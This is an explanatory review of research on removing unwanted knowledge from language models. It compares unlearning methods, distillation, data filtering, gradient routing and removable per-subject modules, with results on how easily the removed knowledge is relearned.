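In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on models in which they had chosen where the knowledge was stored. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They aimed to remove the facts about three groups and keep the rest.

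They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes distinguished the weights that stored the unwanted facts from all the others. AlphaEdit and MemFlex try to locate knowledge before changing it, while SimNPO trains against the unwanted answers without locating them. The fourth method, the oracle, receives the correct weights in advance. These are the results for email addresses:

| Method | Precision in the 1B model (ROC-AUC) | Tokens still reproduced, 1B | Tokens still reproduced, 7B |
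|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The first three methods targeted the right weights at or barely above chance. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and counted how many of the removed addresses it revealed. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, SimNPO leaked fewer and the oracle leaked the fewest. AlphaEdit's leaks show little about returning knowledge, because it had removed so little. MemFlex's leaks are more informative, because in the larger model it initially seemed to forget as well as the oracle, yet many addresses came back.

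This comes closer than any other experiment here to showing an untouched copy, because the facts were in known weights that MemFlex did not target. A direct test would zero those weights after the addresses return and check whether the addresses disappear again. None of the studies described here did this, so suppression remains possible.

Precise targeting also wasn't always necessary. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The oracle's success may be hard to repeat in ordinary models, where nobody knows which weights to target and a fact may not have a compact location.

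### Distillation into fresh weights

Relearning speed is easier to interpret when compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. They also trained a third, randomly initialized model to match the same outputs.

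When Lee, Foote and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the others. The model that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the English-only one. Because all three had behaved alike beforehand, the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. The researchers did not measure where the old ability remained, so the result does not show whether that ability had been suppressed or an untouched copy had survived.

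The experiment suggests a way to avoid both. A developer can apply ordinary unlearning, then use distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new model starts without old copies or suppressed circuits, and it learns only what those outputs convey. Distillation slowed relearning after all three unlearning methods tested, sometimes to nearly the speed of a model trained on filtered data.

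Distillation works less well if the unlearning before it went badly. After RMU, the arithmetic model scored only 62% on the addition and subtraction it should have kept, and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it should have lost. Another method scored 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the model after RMU slowed its relearning, but it still relearned faster than the best distilled models.

The main cost is training another model. To reduce it, Lee, Foote and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

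θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α controls how much of the old model to discard. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

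### Filtering data or choosing the location in advance

Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning the unwanted knowledge, so there should be nothing to suppress or copy. However, it is difficult to find all the relevant text without also removing harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data, much of it harmless.

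In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose where a model will store certain knowledge by controlling which parts of the network each piece of training data can update. They can later delete the part that received the unwanted data. The method can also capture related text that nobody labelled. When they routed learning about the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, an effect they call absorption.

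Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those weights. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

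This limits compensation in two ways. The surviving weights receive no updates from labelled biology text, so that text cannot train a backup outside the reserved part. They were also trained with the reserved part missing, so the final ablation doesn't put the model in a state it wasn't trained in. By contrast, dropout lets the surviving parts learn the missing function from the same data.

The researchers then trained each model on biology until it performed as well as a model that had learned from all the articles:

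| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model with zeroed weights needed about two thirds as much text to regain its performance. The model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth as much. This is strong evidence that RMU left usable knowledge behind, while the zeroed model had to learn much of the subject again. The zeroed model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of similar general ability, its later relearning was about the same as that of a model trained without biology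 articles.

Some unlabelled knowledge leaks into the other weights. In a separate experiment with Spanish and English stories, the surviving weights learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% as many. This share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, the method needed roughly 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Neither this method nor filtering stops someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

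### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on that subject always trains its module and sometimes trains the shared weights too. Training the shared weights on this text more often improves performance on the subject but makes the knowledge harder to remove. After training, a developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

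In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering the training data did, even after a small amount of fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning restored most of what an unlearning method had removed. Training the modular model took about as much compute as training an ordinary one, whereas filtering required a separate training run for each of five combinations of subjects.

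The advantage over filtering appeared when only half of the training data had labels. Roland and colleagues measured the remaining ability as the fraction of ordinary training compute that would produce the same performance on the removed subjects. This fraction was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. Even 0.60 is far from complete removal, partly because general language ability helps a model predict text on any subject.

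Removal became more effective in larger models and stayed close to filtering, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. They measured prediction error and did not test the models on dangerous tasks. It is also unknown whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would move the restricted knowledge into the shared weights.

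All of these methods have trouble removing knowledge that overlaps with knowledge the model should keep. Vaccine research and biological weapons, for example, draw on much of the same biology. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and three unlearning algorithms constant and varied only the model. Unlearning did less damage to useful knowledge in models that represented it more separately from the unwanted knowledge. Reserving weights in advance can encourage that separation, but deleting a module cannot cleanly remove knowledge that both harmful and useful tasks require.
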